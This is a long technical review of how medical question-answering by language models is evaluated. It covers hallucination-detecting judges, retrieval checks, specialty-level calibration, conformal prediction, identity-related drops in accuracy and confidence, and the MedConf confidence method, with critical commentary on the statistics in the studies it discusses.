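A judge's knowledge can also be out of date. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) told a judge to look for fabricated evidence. It caught 90.6% of the invented studies and statistics they had planted, but it also flagged many real studies as fabricated, particularly ones that appeared after its training data ended.

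### Giving the judge a text to check against

Retrieved text can supply information that neither model has, such as a change made to a treatment guideline after their training ended. Comparing the answer with the current guideline would expose the outdated advice and show the doctor which passage the answer contradicts. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) attributes the second advantage only to checks against outside sources.

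*MedScore* (2025) splits medical answers into separate claims and checks each one. It judged more claims to be true when it relied on a language model's knowledge than when it used a collection of medical texts. The model may have accepted errors that the texts contradict, or the search of the texts may have missed support for true claims.

*MedFabric* (Kwok, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the quality of the text matters by rebuilding part of MedHallu so that style could no longer reveal which answers were false. GPT-4o rewrote each human answer in its own style and then added one small error, usually by changing a term or a number. One pair differs only in whether mortality rose in patients "with" or "without" head injuries. The final set has 646 pairs, all of which a model acting as judge had gotten wrong.

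The benchmark uses macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for true answers and for false answers. Guessing scores about 50, and giving every answer the same verdict scores 33.

| Text given to the detector | GPT-4o | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| The correct passage | 91.3 | 71.1 |
| The top search result | 89.5 | 68.2 |
| None | 60.2 | 57.4 |
| A wrong passage | 47.2 | 35.0 |

Without a passage, GPT-4o's 60.2 was the best result of any detector. With the correct passage, it caught most of the errors.

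Qwen's score of 35.0 suggests that it gave almost every answer the same verdict, since doing so would score about 33. It may have rejected true and false answers alike because the wrong passage supported neither. In that case a doctor would get many false alarms, which are a nuisance but less dangerous than missed errors. Kwok and colleagues describe the score as below chance and conclude that the passage misled the model, but a passage on another topic can't indicate which of two nearly identical answers is true, so the model's accuracy was probably still about 50%.

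The score with search results is probably higher than it would be in practice, because each question had one matching passage in a small collection, and the search found it for at least 93% of the questions. To simulate a worse search, Kwok and colleagues gave the detector the correct passage half the time and a wrong one otherwise. They then had it withhold a verdict when the passage shared too little vocabulary with the question. This raised macro F1 from 61.0 to 74.2 but left half the answers without a verdict. The wrong passages were easy to screen out because they shared almost no vocabulary with the questions. A passage about the right drug but the wrong patients would be much harder to screen out.

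Three people with biomedical training scored only 53.3 on a sample of 120 pairs, with a retrieved snippet to consult. Kwok and colleagues treat this as a limit on what any detector can do with a snippet. That is hard to accept because GPT-4o scored 89.5 with retrieved text, although it also wrote the false answers, which may have made them easier for it to spot.

MedHallu and MedFabric don't show how well detectors would catch errors that a model repeats in every sample, because their false answers come from models instructed to write something false. An error that a model makes without such instructions, and that other models have also learned, could be harder for a judge to recognize.

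### Long answers and real errors

Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, studied errors that models had made without being prompted to. They used 540 long answers on mental health and prenatal care in which clinicians had marked what was false. Their system split each answer into claims and searched 30.3 million passages for the ten most relevant to each claim. GPT-5.4 then labeled each claim as supported, refuted, ambiguous or without evidence.

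When only refuted claims counted as errors, the system found 17% of the errors that clinicians had marked in the long answers, compared with 81% on SciFact, a set of expert-written scientific claims. When ambiguous claims and claims without evidence also counted as errors, the share found in the long answers rose to 45%, but the F1 was only 0.057, which implies that about 3 in 100 flags matched a clinician's mark.

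Errors in real answers are probably rare, which is part of the problem. On a smaller sample that five clinicians had double-checked, the system found 26% of the errors when only refuted claims counted, and 56% of its flags were correct. On the full set, only about 6% of its flags were correct, so precision fell much more steeply than recall. Precision drops this way when a detector's false alarm rate stays the same but there are fewer errors to find. Some of the apparent false alarms may also be errors that the clinicians missed.

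A newer judge did not solve the problem. On the double-checked sample, GPT-5.4 found fewer errors than Mistral Small 3, a 24-billion-parameter model from early 2025, which found 35% of them. Better search helped only a little. Replacing the weakest search method with the strongest cut the share of claims without evidence from 26% to 8%, but most of the claims that gained evidence were judged "supported", and the share refuted rose only from 5.0% to 7.1%.

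A relevant passage may still not settle a claim. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a model answers that adults may take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours, but the retrieved passage gives the dose per kilogram of body weight. The judge has to assume a weight and calculate the dose before it can compare the two.

Farrow and colleagues compared retrieval with rubrics, the lists of criteria that many medical benchmarks use for grading. A rubric is written in advance, so it can't list every dose that an answer might get wrong. They planted single errors, such as a wrong dose or a missed contraindication, in answers from OpenAI's o3. Clinical reviewers judged about 80% of a sample of these errors serious enough to change diagnosis or management. Yet a model grading with the rubrics of HealthBench, a large medical benchmark, often gave the original and altered answers the same score, and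 its AUROC for telling them apart was 0.599.

The researchers then took 380 pairs with tied scores and searched for evidence on each claim. This check flagged the planted error in about 78% of the altered answers and did particularly well on wrong doses and fabricated evidence. It also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified those answers, so some of the flags may be correct. Others may be false alarms like those described in *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), in which a judge treats a reasonable medical inference as a hallucination because no source states it explicitly. Either way, a doctor relying on this check would have to review more than half of the unaltered answers.

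## Differences between medical specialties, question types and patients

An average over every branch of medicine may be a poor guide to how well a confidence score works on questions from one specialty, such as cardiology. Testoni and Calixto therefore split 1,810 multiple-choice questions by specialty and question type. They took 870 from MedQA and MedMCQA, 145 for each of six common specialties: gastroenterology, cardiology, obstetrics and gynecology, neurology, infectious diseases and pediatrics. The other 940 came from *MedExQA* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of questions in five fields that the usual datasets rarely include: biomedical engineering, clinical laboratory science, clinical psychology, occupational therapy and speech-language pathology.

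A language model then sorted all the questions into diagnosis, treatment, diagnostic tests, definitions, procedures and "other". Its labels matched one researcher's on 94 of 100 questions.

### Results by specialty

The study covers ten open models and three from OpenAI. Six of the open models are general, two were fine-tuned on biomedical text, and two are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. Semantic entropy, computed here by counting the options a model chose in ten samples, was the strongest score overall, ahead of average token probability, stated confidence and G-NLL. It worked well in nearly every model, including the smallest.

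No model led on everything, however. The main run used a temperature of 0.6. A second run at 1.0 gave these results for semantic entropy in eight of the open models:

| Model | Type | Accuracy, % | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | Reasoning | 83.7 | 0.852 | 0.081 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | General | 78.4 | 0.873 | 0.040 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | Reasoning | 76.7 | 0.898 | 0.119 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Biomedical | 69.9 | 0.856 | 0.093 |
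| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | Biomedical | 66.6 | 0.781 | 0.030 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | General | 58.3 | 0.806 | 0.048 |
| Mistral-7B | General | 47.4 | 0.665 | 0.078 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | General | 42.2 | 0.868 | 0.101 |

In the main run, the poorly calibrated 3B model had a significantly higher AUROC than s1.1-32B, which came second. In obstetrics and gynecology, the 3B model had the best AUROC but answered only 51% of the questions correctly. At a temperature of 1.0, however, it came third, and DeepSeek-R1-70B had both the best AUROC and the worst ECE.

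A weak model can get a high AUROC because many of its errors are guesses. Testoni and Calixto shuffled the answer options before every sample, so if a model defaults to the first option when it can't answer a question, its answer will vary between samples and the error will be easy to detect. A stronger model guesses less often, and a larger share of its errors may be the repeated kind that Tan and colleagues found in larger models. The 3B model's high AUROC is not a reason to prefer it, because a doctor would still have to check about half of its answers.

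In pediatrics, the most accurate open model was not the best calibrated. DeepSeek-R1-70B had the highest accuracy, at about 89%, but Llama-3.1-70B had a better Brier score with an accuracy of about 85%. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.05), and it is one of many comparisons that could have been singled out. DeepSeek was the best calibrated open model in about half of the specialties.

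Most of the specialty results are imprecise because the samples are small. GPT-4.1's AUROC was 0.90 in cardiology and 0.75 in gastroenterology, but it made only about 15 errors in each, so either figure could easily be off by 0.1. Its best result, 0.95 in clinical psychology, is based on about six or seven errors. The threefold spread in ECE that Boie and colleagues found across specialties is imprecise for the same reason. Confidence scores probably work better in some specialties than in others, but 145 questions are too few to rank the specialties.

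### An answer key that may be wrong

Scores were lower in speech-language pathology than in the other ten fields, by far more than chance would explain. The ten open models scored between 27% and 35% on it and all three OpenAI models scored 31%, while guessing would score 25%. GPT-4.1 scored at least 87.5% in each of the other fields.

Kim and colleagues had found the same thing with older models. One version of GPT-4 scored 30.8% on speech-language pathology and at least 90% in each of the other four fields they tested. They suggest that the training data contained too little text on such a specialized subject, but say this is hard to confirm because companies don't publish their training data.

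The answer key seems the more likely cause. If the subject were merely hard, better models should do much better, but GPT-4.1 scored less than three points above the 3B model. The questions don't look especially hard, either. One that Kim and colleagues reproduce requires the model to recognize that a language learning disability causes difficulties in reading and writing. On the five speech-language questions they set aside for human grading, the models' answers were "relatively decent".

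GPT-5 also did well on a different set of questions in the same field. In *Can GPT-5 Support Licensing Examination Preparation?*, Muasher-Kerwin, Hughes and Sanatizadeh gave it 100 questions from commercial preparation material for each of three professions. It got 83% right in speech-language pathology, compared with 79% in occupational therapy and 91% in physical therapy. GPT-5 is newer than the models that failed, but it seems unlikely that one generation of improvement explains the rise from near-guessing to 83%.

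Kim and colleagues shuffled the answer options when they built the set. The answer key for this one field may not match the new order, which would make every model score close to 25% regardless of its ability. This is a guess, but a speech-language pathologist could test it in an afternoon by going through the 130 questions.

A wrong key would distort the uncertainty results as well as the accuracy, because a model that gives the right answer ten times out of ten would be marked as confidently wrong. The distortion would be greatest for the strongest models. Speech-language pathology accounts for about 90 of DeepSeek-R1-70B's roughly 310 errors in the main run, but for only about 93 of the 3B model's 790. The key may therefore explain part of the 3B model's lead in AUROC, but not all of it, since the 3B model also led in obstetrics and gynecology.

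GPT-4.1's AUROC on these questions was 0.50, as expected if the answer key was scrambled, but Testoni and Calixto report an average of its ECE and Brier score of 0.016. These figures can't all be correct, because with an accuracy of 31% and no ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, the Brier score alone would be about 0.21. They conclude that the OpenAI models are well calibrated but discriminate poorly, and the claim about calibration needs checking before anyone relies on it.

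### Biomedical models against general ones

In these comparisons, training on medical text did not consistently make a model's confidence a better guide to whether its answers were right. Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B was more accurate and better calibrated than the general Llama-3.1-8B at a temperature of 1.0, but had a lower AUROC. The general Llama-3.1-70B beat OpenBioLLM-70B on all three measures. The base models differ slightly in version, so medical training may not be the only cause of these differences.

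OpenBioLLM's strengths were also narrow. It had the highest accuracy of the ten open models in biomedical engineering, by a margin of less than one question, but trailed DeepSeek-R1-70B by 14 points in infectious diseases. Kim and colleagues found similarly mixed results for accuracy in older models. Of three medical models built on Llama 2-70B, one was 2.6 points more accurate than the original, one matched it, and one was 2.9 points less accurate.

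The contrast is sharpest on procedure questions. Among the models that Testoni and Calixto compared on these questions, OpenBioLLM was the most accurate open model, at 71.5%, but had the worst calibration and discrimination. A hospital that chose it for that accuracy would get the least useful warnings about wrong answers on procedures.

Procedure questions were the hardest type for most models. The study's conformal prediction results cover only the six common specialties and don't include procedure questions as a type, so most of these questions probably come from the other five fields, which include speech-language pathology. If many come from speech-language pathology, errors in the answer key may again be part of the reason the category looks hard.

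### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers, whereas the methods described so far score a single answer. The set is larger when the model is less sure. Ke, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness Coverage Evaluation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, describe a version that needs only sampled answers, and Testoni and Calixto followed it.

The method starts with calibration questions, whose correct answers are known. The model answers each one 20 times. If $\hat{p}_i$ is the share of samples that chose the correct option on question $i$, the question's score is

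$$S_i = 1 - \hat{p}_i$$

When 17 of 20 samples are correct, the score is 0.15. When none are, it is 1. The researcher sorts the scores and finds the threshold $\hat{q}$ that 90% of them don't exceed. For a new question, the model again answers 20 times, and the answer set contains every option $o$ chosen often enough:

$$C = \{\,o : 1 - \hat{p}(o) \le \hat{q}\,\}$$

Llama-3.1-70B had a threshold of 0.65, so an option had to appear in at least 7 of the 20 samples to be included in the set. If the model chose A 11 times, B 8 times and C once, the set would be {A, B}. If the split were 18, 1 and 1, the set would contain only A.

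The guarantee holds if the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, so that nobody could tell from the scores which one was new (statisticians call this exchangeability). The score of its correct option is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance that it falls in the top tenth, above the threshold, is about 10%. A small correction for the number of calibration questions makes 10% an upper limit. The model doesn't need to be accurate or well calibrated. If it is overconfident, the correct options get high scores on the calibration questions, which raises the threshold and lets more options in.

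Testoni and Calixto calibrated three models on 320 questions from each of the six common specialties. They aimed for 90% coverage, meaning that the answer set should contain the correct option for 90% of test questions.

| Model | Coverage, % | Mean set size | Most common answer right, % | Correct option in any of 20 samples, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.5 | 1.08 | 82.7 | 95.4 |
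| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 93.8 | 1.18 | 89.7 | 98.3 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 90.1 | 1.40 | 79.9 | 96.2 |

DeepSeek did best, with high coverage from small sets. OpenBioLLM needed larger sets to reach the target, as should happen with a less accurate model. DeepSeek's coverage may exceed 90% because 20 samples allow only 21 different scores, so many calibration questions can tie at the threshold and all count as covered.

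Llama's shortfall is harder to explain, because with about 870 test questions, chance would rarely take coverage more than two or three points below the target. Testoni and Calixto blame overconfidence and poor generalization from the calibration questions to the test questions. Overconfidence alone can't be the reason, because the threshold adjusts for it. More likely, the test questions were harder for Llama than the calibration questions, which breaks the assumption behind the guarantee. A hospital would face the same problem if it calibrated on exam questions and then let doctors ask their own.

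The last column of the table shows a limit of building sets from samples. On 4.6% of the questions, Llama never chose the correct option in 20 tries. To cover those questions, the threshold would have to rise to 1, which admits every option and makes the sets useless. The smaller models that Ke and colleagues tested reached that point quickly. For Qwen2.5-3B on MedQA, the average set contained all four options even when the researchers allowed half of the sets to miss the correct answer.

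Ke and colleagues' method exceeded the chosen error limit in some of their own tests, although they conclude that it stayed within it. With a limit of 10%, the sets for Llama-3.2-3B on MedMCQA missed the correct answer 13% to 20% of the time. In the same study, the model's own option probabilities gave a higher AUROC than sampled frequencies in 11 of 12 combinations of model and question set. Token probabilities are therefore probably the better basis for the sets where they are available.

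Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only to the average over all questions. If six specialties are equally common, coverage could be 99% in five of them and 45% in the sixth, which averages to 90%. A doctor in the sixth specialty could not tell from the overall figure that fewer than half of the sets there contain the answer.

The actual differences between specialties were much smaller. OpenBioLLM's coverage ranged from 86.2% in infectious diseases to 92.4% in cardiology and pediatrics. Each specialty had 145 questions, so chance could account for most of this variation. Testoni and Calixto point out that the model missed the coverage target on definition questions, where it reached 86.7%. But the percentages for that type are consistent with a total of only 15 questions, 13 of which the model covered.

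The usual remedy is to calibrate a separate threshold for each specialty, using only questions from that specialty, so that the guarantee applies to each one separately. Testoni and Calixto used a single threshold per model, although 320 calibration questions per specialty would have been enough to try separate thresholds. Separate thresholds become impractical for finer groups, such as pregnant patients with heart failure, because each group needs its own questions with known answers.

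### Hesitation in reasoning traces

Semantic entropy and this form of conformal prediction both need many answers to each question. Testoni and Calixto also tried a signal that takes less computation because it needs only one answer from a reasoning model. They measured the length of the model's written reasoning, known as its trace, in tokens, and counted the self-directed questions and uses of "Wait" in it.

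In their example, a tall 28-year-old man with very flexible joints has sudden, tearing chest pain, and DeepSeek-R1-70B must predict his heart murmur. The model writes "Wait" at least three times as it goes back and forth between two kinds of murmur. It also writes that none of the options is diastolic, although one is. A reader would not trust the answer much, and the counts are meant to measure that impression automatically.

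To turn the counts into a confidence score, the researchers fitted a linear regression to answers already marked right or wrong. For DeepSeek, the fitted formula was

$$\text{confidence} = 0.827 - 0.093\,t - 0.020\,q - 0.084\,w$$

where $t$, $q$ and $w$ are the rescaled counts of tokens, questions and "Wait". The first number is almost the same as the model's accuracy, which suggests that each count was measured from its average. If so, an ordinary trace gets a confidence of about 83%, and a longer or more hesitant one gets less.

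The resulting score did better than the other single-answer methods and came close to semantic entropy in discrimination and calibration. In the five less common fields, it still worked for DeepSeek but helped little for s1.1-32B, the other reasoning model tested. Those fields include the speech-language questions, so the answer key may have affected this result.

The regression used labeled answers to 40% of the questions, or about 724, from the same specialties as the test questions. Semantic entropy used none, which makes the calibration comparison unfair. Fitting a score to right and wrong answers almost guarantees that its average will be close to the model's accuracy, and a hospital with 724 labeled questions could also use them to recalibrate semantic entropy. Discrimination seems to depend less on the labels, since adding up the three counts without any fitting still beat the token-based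 scores in most cases.

The formula doesn't transfer between models. For s1.1-32B, the coefficient of "Wait" was positive, so more hesitation raised the confidence score, and applying DeepSeek's formula would adjust the score in the wrong direction. Longer traces contain more hesitation words, however, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of these words from that of length. The method also requires the full trace, which the OpenAI models in the study did not provide.

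### One added sentence about the patient

Confidence scores can also vary with who the patient is. In a second study, *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) added one sentence to 2,364 MedQA questions about adults, just before the final question. It described the patient's sexual orientation ("The patient identifies as homosexual" or "heterosexual"), religion (Catholic, Muslim or atheist), or both, and was not meant to change the correct answer. They left out questions that already mentioned either subject and analyzed psychiatry questions separately.

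Nine models answered each version ten times, again with the options shuffled, and the confidence score came from semantic entropy. The results for five of the models are below, with changes in accuracy and confidence in percentage points.

| Model | Original accuracy, % | Accuracy, "heterosexual" | Accuracy, "homosexual" | Confidence, "homosexual" | Brier score, "homosexual" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
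| GPT-5.1 | 89.2 | −0.8 | −1.4 | −1.3 | +6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 84.3 | −1.7 | −2.9 | −2.6 | +29% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 78.4 | −1.4 | −3.1 | −0.1 | +11% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 77.4 | −2.7 | −7.2 | −5.5 | +32% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.6 | +0.7 | −0.3 | −1.3 | +4% |

Averaged over all nine models, accuracy fell by 2.7 points with "homosexual" and 1.2 points with "heterosexual". A little under half of the 2.7-point loss may therefore come from adding any such sentence, and the rest from the word "homosexual" itself. A sentence unrelated to identity, such as one about the patient's pet, would have been a better comparison.

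GPT-4.1-mini's result matters most for a doctor who relies on confidence scores, because the doctor would see almost no sign in them that its answers had become less reliable. It made three more errors per hundred questions, but its average confidence hardly changed. OpenBioLLM's confidence did fall, though by less than its accuracy.

Testoni and Calixto call the effect a "calibration crisis", which is too strong. The percentage increases in the Brier score look large because the original scores were small. OpenBioLLM's Brier score rose from about 0.10 to 0.13, and its ECE from 0.050 to 0.069. The Brier score also gets worse when a model makes more mistakes. GPT-5.1's Brier score rose by 6% while its ECE stayed at 0.055, so its calibration probably did not change much.

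The claim that combined identities do more harm than separate ones is also only partly true. Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B lost 5.6 points when the patient was both homosexual and Catholic, compared with 2.4 and 1.1 points for the two descriptions separately. But the combined loss exceeded the sum of the separate losses in only 8 of 27 cases across the nine models and three religions. OpenBioLLM lost less with every combination than with "homosexual" alone.

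The main effect also appeared in other tests. Replacing "homosexual" with "gay" gave similar results. The researchers also removed the answer options and had GPT-5-mini grade the written answers. In that test, GPT-5.1's score fell by 3.8 points when the added sentence used "homosexual" and by 0.6 when it used "heterosexual". A clinician agreed with the grader on 89% of 82 answers. In one case, GPT-5.1 had correctly attributed a patient's kidney failure to cirrhosis. With the added sentence, it attributed the failure to kidney disease caused by HIV instead, which nothing in the case supported, and its confidence stayed high.

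When the description was part of the opening phrase ("a 45-year-old patient who identifies as homosexual") instead of a separate sentence just before the question, the loss fell from 7.2 to 3.5 points for OpenBioLLM and from 3.1 to 1.5 for GPT-4.1-mini. Exam questions seldom include irrelevant details, so a model trained on many of them may treat the separate sentence as a clue. Real patient notes contain many details that are irrelevant to the diagnosis, so the effect could be smaller there. Deleting mentions of sexual orientation would not be a safe fix, because it is sometimes relevant to a patient's care and a model may infer it from the rest of the notes.

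## Patient cases with missing or ambiguous information

An exam question normally contains everything needed to answer it, so the main doubt is whether the model knows enough medicine. A patient who opens a consultation with "I have stomach pain" hasn't yet said enough for anyone to make a diagnosis. Medical records have gaps too. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, cite a survey of 32 US primary care clinics in which 13.6% of visits had missing clinical information.

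A model with perfect medical knowledge can still have good reason to be unsure. Researchers call uncertainty from a lack of knowledge epistemic and uncertainty in the question itself aleatoric. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Answers to Interpretations* that the two have different remedies. A doctor can look up a fact that the model doesn't know, but if the case description leaves out where the pain is, someone has to ask the patient.

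### Why one score can't separate the two

Suppose $p^*$ gives the true probability of each diagnosis, given what the patient has said, and $p$ gives the model's probabilities. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, split the total uncertainty into two parts:

$$\text{CE}(p^*, p) = H(p^*) + \text{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p)$$

The left side is the cross-entropy, a measure of how badly the model's probabilities predict the true diagnosis. $H(p^*)$ is the entropy of the true probabilities, which even a perfect model could not reduce without more information. The KL divergence is the part of the cross-entropy that comes from errors in the model's probabilities, so it is zero for a perfect model.

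In the invented cases below, only appendicitis and gastroenteritis are possible, and each pair of percentages gives appendicitis first. Entropies are in nats.

| Situation | True probabilities | Model's probabilities | $H(p^*)$ | KL | Entropy of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little information, and the model reflects it | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Enough information, but the model doesn't know what it means | 100%, 0% | 50%, 50% | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
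| Too little information, but the model is sure anyway | 50%, 50% | 95%, 5% | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.20 |

Semantic entropy would be 0.69 both for the model that reflects the missing information and for the one that lacks knowledge, although the first case calls for questioning the patient and the second for consulting a textbook. The overconfident model gets a reassuringly low 0.20, and the model that answers "flu" to every fever would get a similarly low score. Tomov and colleagues prove that no score computed only from the model's answer probabilities can tell how much of the uncertainty is epistemic. The proof does not cover methods that use other information, such as the model's internal state or a list of diagnostic criteria.

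Some questions have several plausible answers however much the patient says. Tomov and colleagues give the example of which drug to take for type 2 diabetes, where metformin is one of several plausible choices. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) distinguish three sources of uncertainty: gaps in knowledge, several valid answers, and vague input. They wrote 539 general-knowledge questions in three versions, one for each source, and tested 16 uncertainty scores on five models. They rated each score on a scale where 0 means withholding answers at random and 1 means withholding them in the ideal order. All 16 scores did worse when vague questions were mixed with clear ones: the rating for semantic entropy fell from 0.589 to 0.444, and the rating for stated confidence fell from 0.611 to 0.422. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*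 (2026) found that a separate classifier for ambiguous questions added information that the uncertainty scores lacked, even when those scores were combined.

### Correct but premature diagnoses

Ren and colleagues describe a patient who reports only stomach pain and fever. The model diagnoses food poisoning, which matches the answer key. But the symptoms could also mean appendicitis or a urinary tract infection, so the model was partly lucky. Ren and colleagues conclude that a medical confidence score must reflect whether the information is complete as well as whether the diagnosis is correct.

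In principle, a calibrated probability accounts for both missing and ambiguous information. If 30 of every 100 patients with the same symptoms have food poisoning, the model should give that diagnosis a probability of 30% for all 100, including the 30 who turn out to have it. But a doctor can't tell from the probability alone why it is low, and so doesn't know what to do next.

Premature closure occurs when a doctor stops considering reasonable alternatives after an initial diagnosis. According to *CLIMB* (2026), a benchmark for patients with several conditions at once, a 2005 study found it to be the most common cognitive factor in diagnostic errors in internal medicine. Language models do something similar. In one case in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), Kimi K2 Thinking could have ordered blood tests but immediately diagnosed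 septic shock from pneumonia. The patient had acute leukemia, which a blood count would have revealed.

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, measured how often five frontier models answer when they shouldn't. When the correct option was removed from 500 MedQA questions, the models still chose another option 55% to 81% of the time. They also gave inappropriate answers to an average of 30% of 861 open-ended HealthBench questions and 78% of 191 questions that physicians had written to provoke this error. The MedQA figures may exaggerate the problem because an exam format encourages a model to pick something, but the open-ended questions had no options.

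### Revealing a case in six steps

Most of the medical studies in the previous sections gave the model a complete case. Ren and colleagues instead revealed each case gradually, first a single exchange or sentence (which they call 1%), then 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the information. At each level, Llama-3.1 and GPT-4.1 wrote a diagnosis without answer options to choose from.

Ren and colleagues took their cases from three sources. They used GPT-4.1 to turn 171 structured records of synthetic patients from DDXPlus into conversations. Another 231 cases were doctor–patient dialogues from MediTOD, with the greetings and small talk removed. The other 181 were MedQA questions, which read like medical reports. The researchers kept only cases with more than ten turns or sentences, so that each level added information. Both models' accuracy rose roughly linearly as they were given more of the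 case.

The study compares 27 confidence scores: 10 based on token probabilities, 13 on agreement among repeated answers, and 4 on the model's rating of its own answer. Only 11 work without access to the model's internals, so the study tests far fewer scores on GPT-4.1 than on Llama.

Token scores were the least stable. Mean token entropy did best on MedQA but was no better than guessing on DDXPlus, and the best of the ten token scores had an AUROC of only 0.593 on DDXPlus and 0.560 on MediTOD. Ren and colleagues attribute this to long medical terms such as "Anticholinergic Toxicity", but MedQA diagnoses contain long terms too. The change from report to conversation may matter more, but they didn't test the same cases in both formats.

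Some of the token scores were also weak versions of the methods they represent. One is the highest probability of any token in the diagnosis. Nearly every diagnosis of several tokens contains a token with a probability close to 1, so this score is a poor indicator of whether the diagnosis is right.

Stated confidence had nearly the same best AUROC on MedQA as on the two sets of conversations. It led on both sets of conversations and lost that lead on MedQA only because other methods did better there, though Ren and colleagues describe it as performing poorly on MedQA.

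### What the correlations measure

Ren and colleagues also report how closely confidence follows accuracy as information accumulates. For GPT-4.1's stated confidence, the Pearson correlation was 0.989 on DDXPlus and 0.981 on MediTOD, but the same confidence scores had AUROCs of only 0.682 and 0.628.

The two results are compatible because each correlation appears to use just six pairs of numbers, the average confidence and the accuracy at each information level. The paper's rank correlations support this reading. For six pairs without ties, the formula for Spearman's correlation reduces to

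$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\sum d^2}{35}$$

where $d$ is the difference between the two ranks in a pair. The sum is always even, so the only possible values near the top are 1, 0.943, 0.886, 0.829 and so on. Almost every rank correlation in the paper is one of these values, and the p-values also fit six pairs.

A high correlation therefore shows that average confidence rises with average accuracy, but not that the score can pick out a wrong diagnosis. For example, a score equal to the percentage of the case that the model has seen would give every diagnosis made at the 20% level a confidence of 20, whether right or wrong. Since accuracy rose almost in a straight line with that percentage, this score would have a correlation close to 1, but it would be useless for comparing two patients whose cases are equally complete.

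The AUROCs may have a milder form of the same problem. The paper doesn't say whether each AUROC pools the six levels. If so, the imaginary score would get an AUROC above 0.5, because diagnoses made early in a case are more often wrong.

### MedConf

Ren and colleagues' own method, MedConf, compares what the patient has said with what a medical source would lead a doctor to expect. It has five steps:

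1. The model makes a diagnosis from the information so far.
2. A keyword search retrieves 15 passages about that diagnosis from PubMed, the clinical reference StatPearls, textbooks and Wikipedia.
3. The model turns the passages into a list of expected findings and rates the importance of each as strong, moderate or weak.
4. It marks each finding as supported, missing or contradicted, and quotes the patient's words where they are relevant.
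5. It weighs these marks and states a confidence from 0 to 100.

In the paper's example, a patient reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, and the model diagnoses appendicitis. The list has eight entries. The patient's words support two of them, nausea and fever. The other six are missing, including pain in the lower right abdomen and tenderness on examination, both rated strong, and a raised white blood cell count, rated moderate. Nothing contradicts the diagnosis. MedConf gives it a score of 30, lower than the three existing methods that Ren and colleagues show for comparison:

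| Score | How it arises | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token probability | Average of 0.320, 0.972 and 1.000 | 76 |
| Sample consistency | 10 of 15 answers were appendicitis | 67 |
| Stated confidence | The model explains its reasoning, then gives a number | 60 |
| MedConf | 2 of 8 expected findings supported | 30 |

The example favors MedConf less than it appears to, because multiplying the three token probabilities instead of averaging them gives 0.31, almost exactly MedConf's score, without a search or a list.

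MedConf did have the highest AUROC in all six comparisons:

| Cases | Model | Best existing score | Its AUROC | MedConf's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | Llama-3.1 | Stated confidence | 0.670 | 0.722 |
| DDXPlus | GPT-4.1 | Stated confidence | 0.682 | 0.795 |
| MediTOD | Llama-3.1 | Stated confidence | 0.636 | 0.687 |
| MediTOD | GPT-4.1 | Stated confidence | 0.628 | 0.672 |
| MedQA | Llama-3.1 | Token entropy | 0.766 | 0.796 |
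| MedQA | GPT-4.1 | Agreement | 0.667 | 0.690 |

The lead ranges from 0.023 to 0.113. (The paper's text gives 0.030 to 0.126, and a later table gives 0.772 instead of 0.722 for Llama on DDXPlus.) Each set has about 200 cases, so chance could explain any one of the smaller leads, but it is less likely to explain a lead in all six comparisons.

Ren and colleagues designed both MedConf and the benchmark, and the benchmark suits the method. Five of the six levels withhold part of the case, and MedConf counts what is missing. MedConf also searches medical texts, which none of the existing scores do. When the team removed the search, MedConf's AUROC for Llama on DDXPlus fell to 0.670, the same as for stated confidence. When they kept the passages but skipped the list of findings, the AUROC was 0.657. MedConf's advantage seems to require both the texts and the list.

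MedConf was also less sensitive to repetition than stated confidence was. The researchers added a paraphrase of one or two earlier exchanges, which added no new information. Across three such versions of each case, the standard deviation averaged 12% of the mean for MedConf and 48% for stated confidence.

In simulated consultations, a program kept questioning the patient until the confidence score passed a threshold:

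| Score that decides when to stop | Average number of utterances | Correct diagnoses, % |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token probability | 5.2 | 24 |
| MedConf | 17.8 | 36 |
| Sample consistency | 18.0 | 30 |
| Stated confidence | 25.0 | 36 |

Mean token probability was high almost from the start, so the program ended consultations too early. MedConf matched the accuracy of stated confidence with seven fewer utterances, but nearly two-thirds of the diagnoses were wrong. The length of a consultation also depends on the confidence threshold, which the paper doesn't report. A lower threshold might have shortened the consultations that used stated confidence without reducing their accuracy.

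MedConf is limited because it lists findings only for the diagnosis the model has already chosen. Nausea and fever count in favor of appendicitis even though they fit gastroenteritis just as well. In another version of the case in the paper, the diagnosis is gastroenteritis after the doctor asks more questions and learns that the patient has diarrhea and that the patient's wife and daughter fell ill after the same lunch.

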